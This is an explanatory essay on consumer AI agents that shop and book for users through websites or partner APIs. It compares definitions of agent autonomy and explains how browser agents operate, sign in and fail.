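# Autonomy in AI agents that act for users through websites and partner APIs

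## Delegated agents and the ways they reach a service

A delegated agent is an AI system that acts for a particular person, on that person's instruction. A chatbot can recommend a restaurant, but a delegated agent can also book the table. Consumer agents of this kind include OpenAI's dots, Meta's Muse and the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, and people use them to shop, arrange travel and deal with email. These agents reach services in different ways, which makes their autonomy hard to compare. An agent that orders groceries through a connection the grocer built for it may finish without trouble, but it can do only what the grocer allows. An agent that navigates the open web can reach far more services, though it can also get stuck in far more ways.

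Three parties shape what such an agent does. The user gives the instruction, chooses which accounts to connect and answers the agent's questions. The developer builds and runs the agent, and sets its own limits on it. For example, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the company trained Operator, its browser agent, to decline banking transactions. The service is the shop, bank, airline or other business whose website or systems the agent uses. It decides whether to let the agent in and what to make available to software.

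One company can hold two of these roles. According to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, Muse can sort the recipe videos that a user has saved on Instagram. Meta is then both the developer and the service. Services also build their own assistants. Since June 2026, DoorDash has had a chatbot that takes food orders, which it is presumably happy for customers to use.

### One errand by two routes

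Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes in size 9, for under $120, delivered by Friday.

An agent that uses a browser works on web pages as a person would, by reading, clicking, typing and scrolling. To buy running shoes, for example, it opens a shop's website, searches for "running shoes" and filters by size and price. It finds a pair at $112, selects the size and adds the shoes to the cart. The delivery date may appear only after the agent enters an address, and shipping may raise the total to $121. The agent then has to look for another pair or ask whether the user's price limit included shipping. The remaining steps are sign-in and payment. Users take part in several of these steps when ChatGPT uses OpenAI's cloud browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells them to approve access to the website if ChatGPT asks, sign in through a secure form, complete any two-factor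 check and review requests for confirmation.

On the API route, the agent sends structured requests instead of using web pages. An application programming interface, or API, is a fixed list of operations that a service offers to software. The agent's first request might be a product search with three fields filled in: running shoes, size 9, maximum price $120. The shop's system returns the matching pairs with their prices and delivery dates. The agent drops any that would arrive after Friday, then sends a second request to place the order, with an address and a means of payment. It has no menus to misread or pop-ups to close, but it is limited to what the API offers. If the API has no field for the delivery date, the agent can't tell which shoes will arrive by Friday, even if the shop's website displays the date. If the API covers searches but not orders, the agent can find the shoes but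 the user has to buy them.

The user often doesn't choose the route. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT selects the cloud browser when a task seems to need it, but may use a connected app instead if the app can do the job directly. Two people who ask for the same shoes could therefore get them by different routes.

### Route and consent are separate matters

An agent can reach a service through an API or a browser, with or without the service's consent. All four combinations occur, so the route alone doesn't show whether the service has agreed to the access. Partner access is access that the service has agreed to, by either route, usually under terms it sets.

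The simplest case is a partner API. Dots can order groceries from Instacart through a plugin, an add-on that connects the agent to an outside app. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that more than 10,000 plugins are available. Apps for ChatGPT run on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and services. In the shoes example, the retailer would need to have built such a connection and chosen which operations to include.

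An agent can also use an API without a deal between its developer and the service. Many services publish an API for any programmer who accepts the terms, and the agent then signs in with the user's own credentials. Engadget reports that Muse can set up such a connection itself wherever a public API exists. The service has consented to software access in general and has the user as a customer, but it has made no agreement about this agent and may not know that an agent sent the request.

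Operator is the clearest example of a browser agent that had the services' agreement. It used ordinary websites through screenshots and a virtual mouse and keyboard, but OpenAI had worked directly with DoorDash, Uber and five other companies to make sure it could use their sites (Crouse, 2025, *Operator*). A website can also agree without a launch partnership by "allowlisting" an agent's browser, which means setting the site's security systems to let it through. OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, an index of its help pages, lists a guide for site owners on allowlisting the cloud browser.

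An agent can also reach a service through a browser, without the service's agreement. Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse from shopping on its site, citing security and customer experience, and said that Meta never asked for permission, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Meta Muse, the AI Agent*. Whether a website may turn away an agent sent by its own customer is disputed.

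A service's place among these four can change over time and differ between types of customer. In 2025, DoorDash agreed to let Operator's browser use its site. In 2026, it published an MCP connection through which other companies' chatbots can place orders for business customers (etailment, *DoorDash*, 2026). A useful description of DoorDash's position therefore specifies which agents it works with, by which route, and for which customers.

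### The main consumer agents

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan. Its model combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) stressed that the model could use the buttons, menus and text fields that people see, without a special API. The launch partners were DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable, Priceline, StubHub, Thumbtack and Uber. Operator gave control back to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out), and whenever it got stuck. It had trouble with complicated interfaces such as calendars.

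In July 2025 OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browsing with the company's research tool and ran on its own virtual computer (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*). OpenAI has since retired ChatGPT agent and now directs users to ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks, and to the cloud browser (*ChatGPT agent*).

Dots, which OpenAI introduced on 29 September 2026, are the current successor to Operator. Operator waited for a task, but according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a dot is always on, has its own cloud computer, runs on the GPT-6 Astra model and keeps working on a goal between conversations. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026), a dot with no assigned work does research through read-only connections, which let it look things up but not send or buy anything. At first only Pro and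 Business Premium subscribers could have one, and the Pro offer excluded the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan and to Plus and Pro users in those European countries, and added a view in which users can monitor, stop or redirect a dot's background work (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Dots can now also sign in to websites with passwords from 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager, whereas Operator had to leave signing in to the user. US Plus subscribers also got ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI had first given to a limited number of Pro users in November. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. Wallet then charges the card using a token in place of the card details, so neither the dot nor the merchant receives those details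 (Perez, *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you*).

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, for adults in the United States. It too runs on a virtual machine in the cloud, with a browser that the user can watch, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It has a free tier, and plans at $20 and $100 a month provide more usage. Muse connects to Google Workspace, Ticketmaster, OpenTable and Spotify, among others. Later in September Meta announced that Walmart, Best Buy, Gap, Sephora and other retailers would integrate with Muse for shopping inside the app, according to IBTimes Australia's *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*. Muse therefore mixes partner access, public APIs and uninvited browsing, so a general statement about how it works is likely to be true of only some of its tasks.

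Comet is a web browser for computers and phones, with an AI assistant in a panel beside the page. The assistant can summarise what is on the screen, book hotels, send emails and complete purchases, as Shrivastava reported in *Perplexity's Comet browser arrives on Apple iPad with multi-window feature*. Perplexity once charged $200 a month for Comet. By March 2026 the browser was free, according to NDTV Profit's *Perplexity Rolls Out Comet Browser On iPhone*. In September, however, Perplexity began to require credits for its Computer product before the assistant could control the browser, the ability that matters most here. Paying subscribers complained, as Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*. Computer is a newer system that splits a job into subtasks and hands them to several agents. Perplexity's attention seems to have shifted towards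 such systems. In November it launched Teammates, always-on agents that each have their own desktop and browser, for subscribers who pay $200 a month, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*.

### How much people use them

Muse has the largest published usage figures. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in late October that it drew more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in its first month and a half, and that roughly a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use. More than 25% of users had shopped with it, and the average purchase was above $200, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption*. That share of users would be at least 2.5 million people, though "shopped" may well include people who compared prices and bought nothing.

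By contrast, the services report very few orders from agents. In the busiest week of October, around Halloween, AI agents booked four Uber rides and placed 500 Uber Eats orders, out of about 320 million rides and orders, according to company figures cited in etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026). That is fewer than two in every million. DoorDash had received only a few hundred orders from outside agents such as Muse since it began accepting them, while it delivers three million orders on an average day. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the share of bookings made with agents negligible, according to TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*.

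These numbers are less contradictory than they look. Booking a ride in Uber's app takes 50 seconds on average, and reordering a favourite meal takes 90, so an agent can save the user almost no time. It could save more on a $200 purchase that involves comparing several shops, and buying the shoes, with a size, a price limit and a deadline, is closer to that. The counts of agent orders may also be somewhat low, because a service might not recognise an agent that clicks through the ordinary website in the user's account.

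Tony Xu, who runs DoorDash, gave a different explanation in August, saying that the AI companies were putting business customers and coding tools first, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Says Agentic Traffic Is Low, but AI Gains Are Not* (2026). That explanation looks weaker now, because Muse and dots arrived the next month and the orders still didn't come, although two months is not long for people to change how they order food. Lack of trust is probably part of the reason. In a survey of 1,500 US consumers by the investment bank Oppenheimer, 58% said they would not share passwords with any AI agent, IBTimes Australia reports, and an agent without a password can do little on a site that requires an account.

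### Capability, authority and autonomy

Vishal Shah, a vice president for AI products at Meta, told Engadget that Muse "isn't really limited in what it can do", because it can write software for itself. Amazon's block shows why capability needs to be distinguished from authority. Capability is what an agent can do if nothing stops it, and authority is what the user, the developer and the service have permitted it to do. An agent might be able to find the shoes on Amazon and have the user's permission to spend $120 there, but still lack Amazon's permission. Autonomy concerns how much of the errand the agent decides and carries out itself, though people who study agents disagree about what should count towards it.

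## Competing definitions of autonomy

Under the simplest definition, used in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an agent is autonomous to the extent that its developer designs it to operate without user involvement. Other researchers count the decisions left to the agent, or treat autonomy as one property among several. Many philosophers reserve the word for beings that set their own goals. How autonomous an agent is when it runs the shoe errand depends on which definition is used.

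### Acting without the user

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, and each takes its name from the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user controls | The shoe errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The whole plan and every decision. The agent helps on request and acts on its own suggestions only if the user accepts them. | The user shops, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reviews. |
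| 2 | Collaborator | The user can edit the plan, do some of the steps and take over the agent's work at any time. | The agent finds several pairs, the user picks one, and the agent fills the cart. |
| 3 | Consultant | Preferences and feedback. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over. | The agent runs the errand but asks about brands, cushioning and colour along the way. |
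| 4 | Approver | Sign-off on important actions, and help when the agent can't continue. | The agent picks a pair, then asks for a password and for approval to pay. |
| 5 | Observer | An off switch. The user can read a log of the agent's activity but can't change its course. | The shoes arrive. |

Levels 3 and 4 differ in what the agent asks the user. A level 3 agent might ask what matters to the user in a running shoe, whereas a level 4 agent has already chosen a pair and asks the user to approve it. Feng and colleagues put Operator at level 2, presumably because its user could take over the browser at any point.

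On the browser route, the user may have to step in several times, from sign-in to payment. On the API route, with an account already connected, the user may only have to approve the purchase. This definition concerns what the developer designed, so if the developer built one agent that contacts its user only when it is stuck or about to spend money, both runs are at level 4. The API run looks more autonomous because the agent met more obstacles in the browser. Even an API purchase that needed no contact would not reach level 5 if the user could have stepped in. However, the test that Feng and colleagues propose for scoring agents assigns a level according to the least user involvement with which the agent succeeds, and by that test the API run would probably score higher.

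The idea of grading a machine by the human's share of the work dates back to at least 1978. That year Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, published a scale with ten levels of automation. In its best-known wording, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. It reports only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

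A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, which the user has to approve, is at level 5 on the older scale. That scale makes some distinctions that the newer one lacks. It includes a level for an agent that announces it will buy the shoes in ten minutes unless the user objects. It also separates an agent that reports each purchase from one that leaves the user to find the charge on a card statement, which matters a good deal when the agent works all night. But it barely covers shared planning, the main feature of level 2 on the newer scale.

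Sheridan later worked with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens on a version that grades four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose AI agent, draws on this work to argue that the right level depends on the function, not the whole system. A single level would be misleading for a shoe-buying agent that can search without supervision but needs approval to pay. An idle dot, whose connections are read-only, is an extreme case.

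### How much the user leaves open

An agent can work unsupervised and still decide almost nothing. Suppose the user names the shop, the exact model and the size, and the agent places the order without further contact. The agent is highly autonomous if autonomy means freedom from supervision, yet it has only followed instructions. Theories of delegation were developed to address this problem decades before language-model agents existed.

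In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi analyse delegation between a client and a contractor, either of which could be a person or a program. They treat a task as a pair, an action and its intended result. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and the contractor only executes it. In open delegation, the client may name just the result and leave the contractor to find a plan. The client can also leave the timing to the contractor. For example, an agent told to "buy the shoes when the price is good" has to decide what a good price is and when to act. They call the decisions that the client passes to the contractor "discretion".

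Clients delegate openly partly to save effort, but Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a client often can't specify the task fully, because the plan depends on local and current facts the client doesn't have. For example, a user who wants an item in size 9 by Friday doesn't know which shops have it in stock.

On this account, a contractor becomes more autonomous as the client specifies less, hands over more decisions, and gives up control, which here means checking that the action worked. The client can do the check, give it to the contractor or a third party, or leave it undone. If an agent orders size 9 shoes, for example, someone should check that the confirmation doesn't show a 9.5. An agent that checks its own order is more autonomous than one that sends the user a screenshot to check.

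In the shoe errand, the user gives the same instruction and delegates the same discretion on both routes, but the route affects how much of that discretion the agent can use. In a browser, the agent can choose among shops, change its search, compare return policies and try another shop when shipping brings the total to $121. With one retailer's API, the retailer has already settled the choice of shop and most of the order of steps, so the agent mainly picks a pair from the results.

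The number of decisions a browser agent makes is a poor measure of its autonomy. Many of them are about which menu to open or how to close a pop-up, and the user would rather they weren't needed. The user might care about the choice between a $112 pair of shoes that arrives on Thursday and a $95 pair with thinner soles, and both browser agents and API agents can face that choice.

Discretion also brings initiative. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish several levels of help:

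- Literal help does exactly what the client asked. The agent buys the shoes.
- Overhelp does more than that without changing the plan. The agent also applies a discount code.
- Critical help reaches the result by another plan. The user had named a shop, but the agent buys the same shoes elsewhere because the shop is out of stock.
- Hyper-critical help serves an interest that the client overlooked, and drops the task. The agent finds that the user ordered an identical pair last week, so it buys nothing.

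Each step up in autonomy relies more on the agent's judgement and makes it more likely that the user gets something unexpected. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept this trade-off, noting that a more intelligent and autonomous contractor is less passively obedient. In practice, a browser agent can find another shop when the named one fails, whereas an agent with only one retailer's API may recognise a better plan but be unable to carry it out.

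### One dimension among several

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and distinguish it from three other properties. Efficacy is an agent's power to affect its environment, and it depends on how much the agent can change and how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity ranges from a single, direct aim to a set of subgoals the agent must balance and put in order. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can do. Each of the four properties has a scale from 0 to 5, and the scores make up an agent's profile.

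The autonomy scale comes from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving vehicles. At level 3, an agent does most tasks alone but needs its principal, the person it acts for, to decide critical matters. At level 4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances and has human oversight in the rest. At level 5, it acts autonomously without oversight.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
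|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score autonomy separately from generality, so being narrow doesn't lower an agent's autonomy score. They give AlphaGo, which can only play Go, the same autonomy score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that could operate a computer. They rate the Waymo car as more autonomous than either, but less general than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, and the systems are old.

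The partner-API agent rates as more autonomous than the browser agent but less general. Like the car, it fits level 4, because it can do the whole errand within the circumstances that the retailer's API covers. The browser agent is more like the language model with tools, at level 3, because it can attempt much more but still turns to the user for critical steps. Goal complexity is the same for both, since size, price and deadline don't depend on the route. The purchase also has the same effect either way, a charge of about $112 and a parcel.

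The scales are not quite as separate as that answer requires, because breadth also affects the autonomy score. Level 1 autonomy covers an agent that can do a single automated task, and level 2 covers a range of tasks. An agent that reorders one brand of coffee every month and never contacts anyone belongs near the bottom by number of tasks but near the top by independence.

### Self-government

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it follows a law that it gives to itself, and heteronomous when the law comes from anything else, including the person's own appetites. Harry Frankfurt emphasized the ability to reflect on one's desires. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate this ability with the example of eating. A dog eats because it is hungry, whereas a person can wonder why stress makes them eat and decide to stop.

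By either standard, the shoe-buying agent isn't autonomous, whether it uses a website or a partner API. Its goal came from the user, and its disposition to pursue users' goals came from the developer's training. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy, roughly latitude in how to do a task as against having goals of one's own. The agent has at most executive autonomy. A human personal shopper also pursues someone else's goal but has both kinds of autonomy, because the shopper took the job for reasons of their own and can turn down a request or quit.

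Idle dots are a slightly harder case, because no one tells them what to look into. They still choose topics on behalf of their users, within limits that OpenAI set. A philosopher in Kant's tradition would probably regard this as no more than a very open instruction.

*Emergence of Autonomy in Contemporary Artificial Agents* responds to an article in which Arnellos, Spyrou and Darzentas argued that an artificial system such as a robot can't be genuinely autonomous. The response accepts the conclusion as sound but calls it a simple consequence of their definitions. Defining autonomy as self-government likewise rules out every delegated agent in advance, which leaves no way to compare how autonomous such agents are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this problem by not requiring an agent to have humanlike mental states. Falcone and Castelfranchi set aside the possibility that the contractor has goals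 of its own. That choice is sensible for delegated agents, because one that bought things for its own purposes would be malfunctioning.

### Whether a narrow choice counts against autonomy

Feng and colleagues claim that developers can decide an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and environment. To support this, they describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, would handle the same research request at each of the five levels. Only the agent's design changes between levels, so any difference in how it works must come from the design.

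They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent with few tools has little agency. Their example is an agent that can use only a calculator API but runs in the background all day, processing large numbers of calculations without supervision. It has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with access to one retailer's API can therefore be as autonomous as one with access to the whole web.

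The demonstration shows that autonomy can vary while capability and environment stay the same, but the claim also requires autonomy to stay the same when they vary, and Feng and colleagues concede that both clearly influence it. The autonomy certificates they propose would even need renewal after a change of tools or environment. If the retailer's API leaves out delivery dates, an agent designed to contact the user only when stuck will get stuck, and the user will have to look up the date. The user is then more involved than before, even though the developer's design hasn't changed.

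Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on who should be liable when an agent causes harm, includes an agent's environment in its definition of autonomy. It sorts agents into five levels by the breadth of their functions, by who decides when and how they act, and by whether they operate in a closed system, on limited domains or in an open environment such as the web. It associates earlier and more basic agents with pre-approved APIs and web domains. Under this scheme, an agent that can use only a partner's API would tend to rank below one that can use the open web, even if the API-only agent never needs help.

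The purpose of the brief explains part of the disagreement. Interface wants liability to shift from the user towards the developer as the user loses control, and an agent on the open web can do things its user would never have foreseen. The brief describes limiting the domains an agent can visit and requiring approval for its payments as checks that reduce risk. A court deciding who should bear the cost of a bad purchase may not care which check was missing. But both checks could affect risk without both being part of autonomy. Interface itself points to a similar table from the AI company Hugging Face that leaves out access to the world.

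A better argument for counting the environment, and one that doesn't depend on liability, is that an agent with few options has little discretion. If the retailer's API returns one pair of shoes and accepts one command, the agent can only buy them or not, and leaving it unsupervised doesn't give it more to decide. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, drawing on Daniel Dennett, note that philosophers have sometimes connected autonomy with "degrees of freedom", the range of actions open to an agent. The driving levels also count the environment to some extent, since a level 4 car drives itself only under certain conditions and a level 5 car does so under all of them.

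Empowerment is a mathematical measure of an agent's range of options, defined as the agent's capacity to influence, through its actions, what it will later perceive. In the simplest case, where every action works reliably and the agent can bring about *n* distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ *n* bits. An agent that can order any of 8 pairs of shoes has 3 bits, and one that can order any of 1,024 pairs has 10. Errors reduce empowerment, so a browser agent that often selects the wrong size has less than the number of shoes on the web would suggest. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention empowerment as a way to gauge efficacy, which they treat as separate from autonomy.

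Defenders of the narrower definition can reply that this confuses autonomy with scope. A learner driver with an instructor can take any road in the city, and so has more scope than a train driver alone in the cab, who can go only where the track leads. But few people would call the learner more autonomous. If scope counted, an agent would also become more autonomous each time its developer connected it to another shop, even if the same people still made the same decisions.

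The reply works well against the argument about shops for other errands, but badly against the argument about options within an errand. Access to other shops affects the agent's coverage, the share of a user's requests that it can attempt at all, but not who runs this errand. If the user left the choice of shoe to the agent and the API offers only one pair, however, the agent loses more than scope, because the retailer has made a decision that the user meant the agent to make.

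The notation in *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) helps to locate the dispute. It defines a delegation envelope, the set of actions that an agent may take without asking:

*D* = {*a* ∈ *A* : *σ*(*a*) and *ε*(*a*) and *π*(*a*) and *ι*(*a*)}

*A* contains every action available to the agent. The four conditions are, roughly, that the action fits what the user meant, that the agent has enough evidence for it, that it follows the required procedure and that the relevant institutions allow it. The agent acts when an action is inside *D*, must ask when it is on the boundary, and must refer the matter to someone else or abstain when it is outside. A second version replaces certainty with a probability that all four conditions hold, which must clear a threshold. As the action becomes more serious, the threshold never falls and can rise. Reading a product page then needs less confidence than paying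 for the product.

With a partner's API, *A* might contain only two actions, a search and an order, and both lie inside *D* if the user has approved purchases under $120 in advance. In a browser, *A* contains thousands of possible clicks and keystrokes, and *D* may contain most of them, but not the two-factor check. The browser agent therefore has the larger envelope, although the API agent has a larger share of the errand's necessary actions inside its envelope, in this case all of them. Feng and colleagues are interested in something close to this share, and Interface also gives weight to the envelope's size. Neither approach is a mistake, but a partner's API can raise the share while reducing the size.

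### Dependence on the developer and the service

Another weakness of scales of user involvement is that they measure an agent's independence only from its user. Suppose a grocer's API starts replacing any out-of-stock item automatically, so the agent no longer has to ask its user about substitutes. The agent appears more autonomous on such a scale because the user is less involved, but it isn't deciding anything new, since the grocer now makes the decision that the user used to make.

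*Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) defines autonomy as relational. An agent is autonomous from a particular party, with respect to a particular goal and a resource the goal requires. If it lacks the resource and the other party has it, the agent depends on that party. *A Taxonomy of Autonomy in Multiagent Organisation* (Schillo and Fischer, 2004) builds on Castelfranchi's work and concludes that autonomy is not a single quantity. An agent may depend on others for information, plans, goals, resources or permission, and it can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. Permission differs from the rest because an agent that accepts someone else's authority may have to stop even when it has all the skills and resources it needs.

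For the shoe errand, the dependencies might look like this:

| Party | Browser route, no agreement with the shop | Partner API |
|---|---|---|
| User | The goal, the money, help with sign-in and two-factor checks, answers when the agent is stuck | The goal, the money, an account connection made once |
| Developer | The model, the cloud browser, rules about what the agent may buy | The model, the connection to the retailer, rules about what the agent may buy |
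| Service | Pages that the agent can read, and no block | The list of operations, the data that they return, continued access |

Neither agent is independent of its developer. Operator was trained to decline bank transfers, and a user willing to approve one couldn't overrule that training. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition leaves some room for such limits, because it allows external control to come from another AI system or a control mechanism as well as from a person. Their levels of autonomy, however, refer only to the principal.

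An agent's autonomy is affected by how many alternatives it has for each dependency, as well as by how many dependencies it has. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) distinguishes OR-dependence, in which an agent needs any one of several others, from AND-dependence, in which it needs all of them. A browser agent that can buy from dozens of shops has an OR-dependence on them, so no single shop can stop the errand, whereas an agent with only one partner can't complete it without that partner. Both agents also have an AND-dependence on the user's money, the developer's servers and at least one willing shop.

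But alternatives help only if the agent can use them. In the same paper, an agent has the power to achieve a goal only if its probability of success is above a high threshold. Suppose an agent completes 95% of its purchases through a partner's API but only 60% on any one website. If it can try three websites, and its failures are independent, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. With a fourth website the figure is about 97%, which is higher than through the API. In practice the failures won't be independent. An agent that can't use the date picker on one shop's website will probably have the same trouble on the next, and the user will then have to make the purchase.

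Less supervision doesn't guarantee that agents exercise more judgement, either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes chains in which one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third. If each complies with any request that seems acceptable, a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain unexamined, and each agent acts as an "unthinking router". A multi-agent system such as Perplexity's Computer could in principle complete the shoe errand this way, asking the user no questions but possibly buying a child's size 9 by mistake.

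Castelfranchi and Falcone also observe that joining an organisation limits an agent's autonomy but can supply powers and resources that increase it. Partner access similarly takes away the agent's choice of shop and makes it rely on the retailer for data and continued access, but the agent no longer needs the user to sign in or help when it gets stuck on a page. A user who wants decent shoes by Friday may well prefer that arrangement, but one who wants the cheapest pair on the web would be better off with an agent that can use other shops.

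## Acting through web pages

Companies design their websites for people, so a browser agent has to work out what is on a page before acting on it, and it does this again after every click.

### The browser loop

A browser agent works in a loop. Its software captures the current page and sends it to the model, along with the user's instruction and a record of the steps so far. The model picks an action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. The browser carries out the action, and the software captures the page again. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or when the agent needs something from the user.

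The model can receive the page as a screenshot or as code. A screenshot shows roughly what a person would see, and the model outputs a position on it, such as 640 pixels from the left and 310 from the top. ChatGPT agent worked from screenshots, according to OpenAI. The page's code is text that lists the buttons, links and fields, so the model can pick "Add to cart" by name. But the code of a shop's page can be very long, and it may include text that no visitor sees. Some agents use both screenshots and code.

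For the running shoes (size 9, under $120, delivered by Friday), the loop might go like this:

| Turn | What is on the page | Action the model picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop's home page, behind a cookie notice | Click "Reject all" |
| 2 | The home page, with a search box | Type "running shoes" and press Enter |
| 3 | 480 results and a column of filters | Tick size 9 |
| 4 | 96 results | Enter 120 as the maximum price |
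| 5 | 31 results, the first of them an advertisement | Click a pair at $112 |
| 6 | The product page | Select size 9 |
| 7 | The product page, with size 9 selected | Click "Add to cart" |
| 8 | The cart, with an $8 cleaning kit already ticked | Untick the kit |
| 9 | The cart, at $112 | Click "Checkout" |
| 10 | An address form | Type the user's address |
| 11 | Delivery on Thursday, $9 for shipping, total $121 | Ask the user whether the limit includes shipping |

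After eleven turns, the agent still hasn't signed in or paid. If the user says the limit does include shipping, the agent has to go back to turn 5.

All this takes time because the model has to process a new capture at every turn. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model and an update to the software around it together finish website tasks from the Mind2Web set 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

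### Where the browser runs

In a court brief supporting Perplexity against Amazon, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, described Comet as having three parts. An ordinary browser on the user's computer loads the pages. An assistant, also on the user's computer, reads the page on display and automates some of the browsing. A model on Perplexity's servers receives the user's instruction and some information about the page, and determines what to do next.

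When a Comet user asks for shoes, the user's computer contacts the shop and does the clicking, while a model on Perplexity's servers decides where to click. The brief emphasises that those servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon complains that Comet passes information from Amazon's site to Perplexity's servers, which can also be true.

Dots and Muse use cloud computers that their developers run. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* explains that a dot can't reach the files on its user's laptop unless the user allows it. Shivam writes in *Meta's Muse AI agent can book, buy, and browse for you* that Muse's virtual machine holds the agent, its browser and the user's data.

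The main advantage of a cloud browser is that it can keep working when the user's computer is off, such as by watching for a price drop overnight. The disadvantage is that it starts without any of the user's logins. Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT's cloud browser has its own cookies and doesn't access the tabs, saved passwords or sessions on the user's device. Comet, by contrast, can use an account the user is already signed in to. A shop may also be more suspicious of a visit from a data centre than of one from a customer's home.

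### Signing in without showing the model a password

A model can use an account without knowing the password. With ChatGPT agent, the user took control of the browser to sign in, and the software stopped taking screenshots until the user handed control back. This kept the password from the model, but the user had to be present to sign in.

A password manager can enter the login details instead. With 1Password for Anthropic's Claude, the agent requests access to a login and the user approves it in 1Password's desktop app. 1Password then fills in the username and password on the page, so they never reach the model or pass through Anthropic's systems. Dots also sign in with saved passwords that are hidden from the model. Card details can be protected in a similar way. When Muse pays through Link, a payment service from Stripe, Link generates a single-use card number.

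These methods protect the password better than the account. After a login, the website gives the browser a cookie, a short code that identifies the user on later visits. Notebookcheck points out that the cookie in ChatGPT's cloud browser gives access to the account without the password or the second factor, and remains in the browser for later tasks until it expires. An agent that never saw the password can still read the user's past orders, change the delivery address or buy something, unless another safeguard stops it.

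### What the route makes possible

Website owners don't have to prepare for an agent that uses a browser. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, to navigate software much as a person does, so that developers don't have to build an integration for every application. Dots have thousands of plugins, but the web has many millions of sites. A local shoe shop with a simple website may never build a connection for agents, but a browser agent can still use its site.

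A browser agent can also use every function of a site that a person can, including those the company would have no reason to put in an API. Tom's Guide describes a dot that fills carts at several food delivery services and compares the totals, including estimated taxes and a tip. OpenAI suggests using the cloud browser to request quotes through businesses' contact forms, or to find a tracking number in the user's email and look it up on the courier's page. A single company would be unlikely to build a connection for these errands, because each involves several companies. A browser agent can also try another shop when the first has no size 9, if the other shop's site allows the agent access.

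### Where it breaks down

Some failures start when a model misreads a page. It may mistake a women's size 9 shoe for a men's, or read "from $95" as the price of the pair in the picture. It may also click the wrong spot. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find the right place to click in screenshots of crowded professional software. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%. Most shops' pages are simpler, but an agent clicks many times in one errand, so it has many chances to miss.

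Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error makes the task fail, it will complete a 30-step purchase with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 97%. Real agents do better than this calculation suggests because they can notice that they are on the wrong page and go back, but going back doesn't cancel an order for the wrong item.

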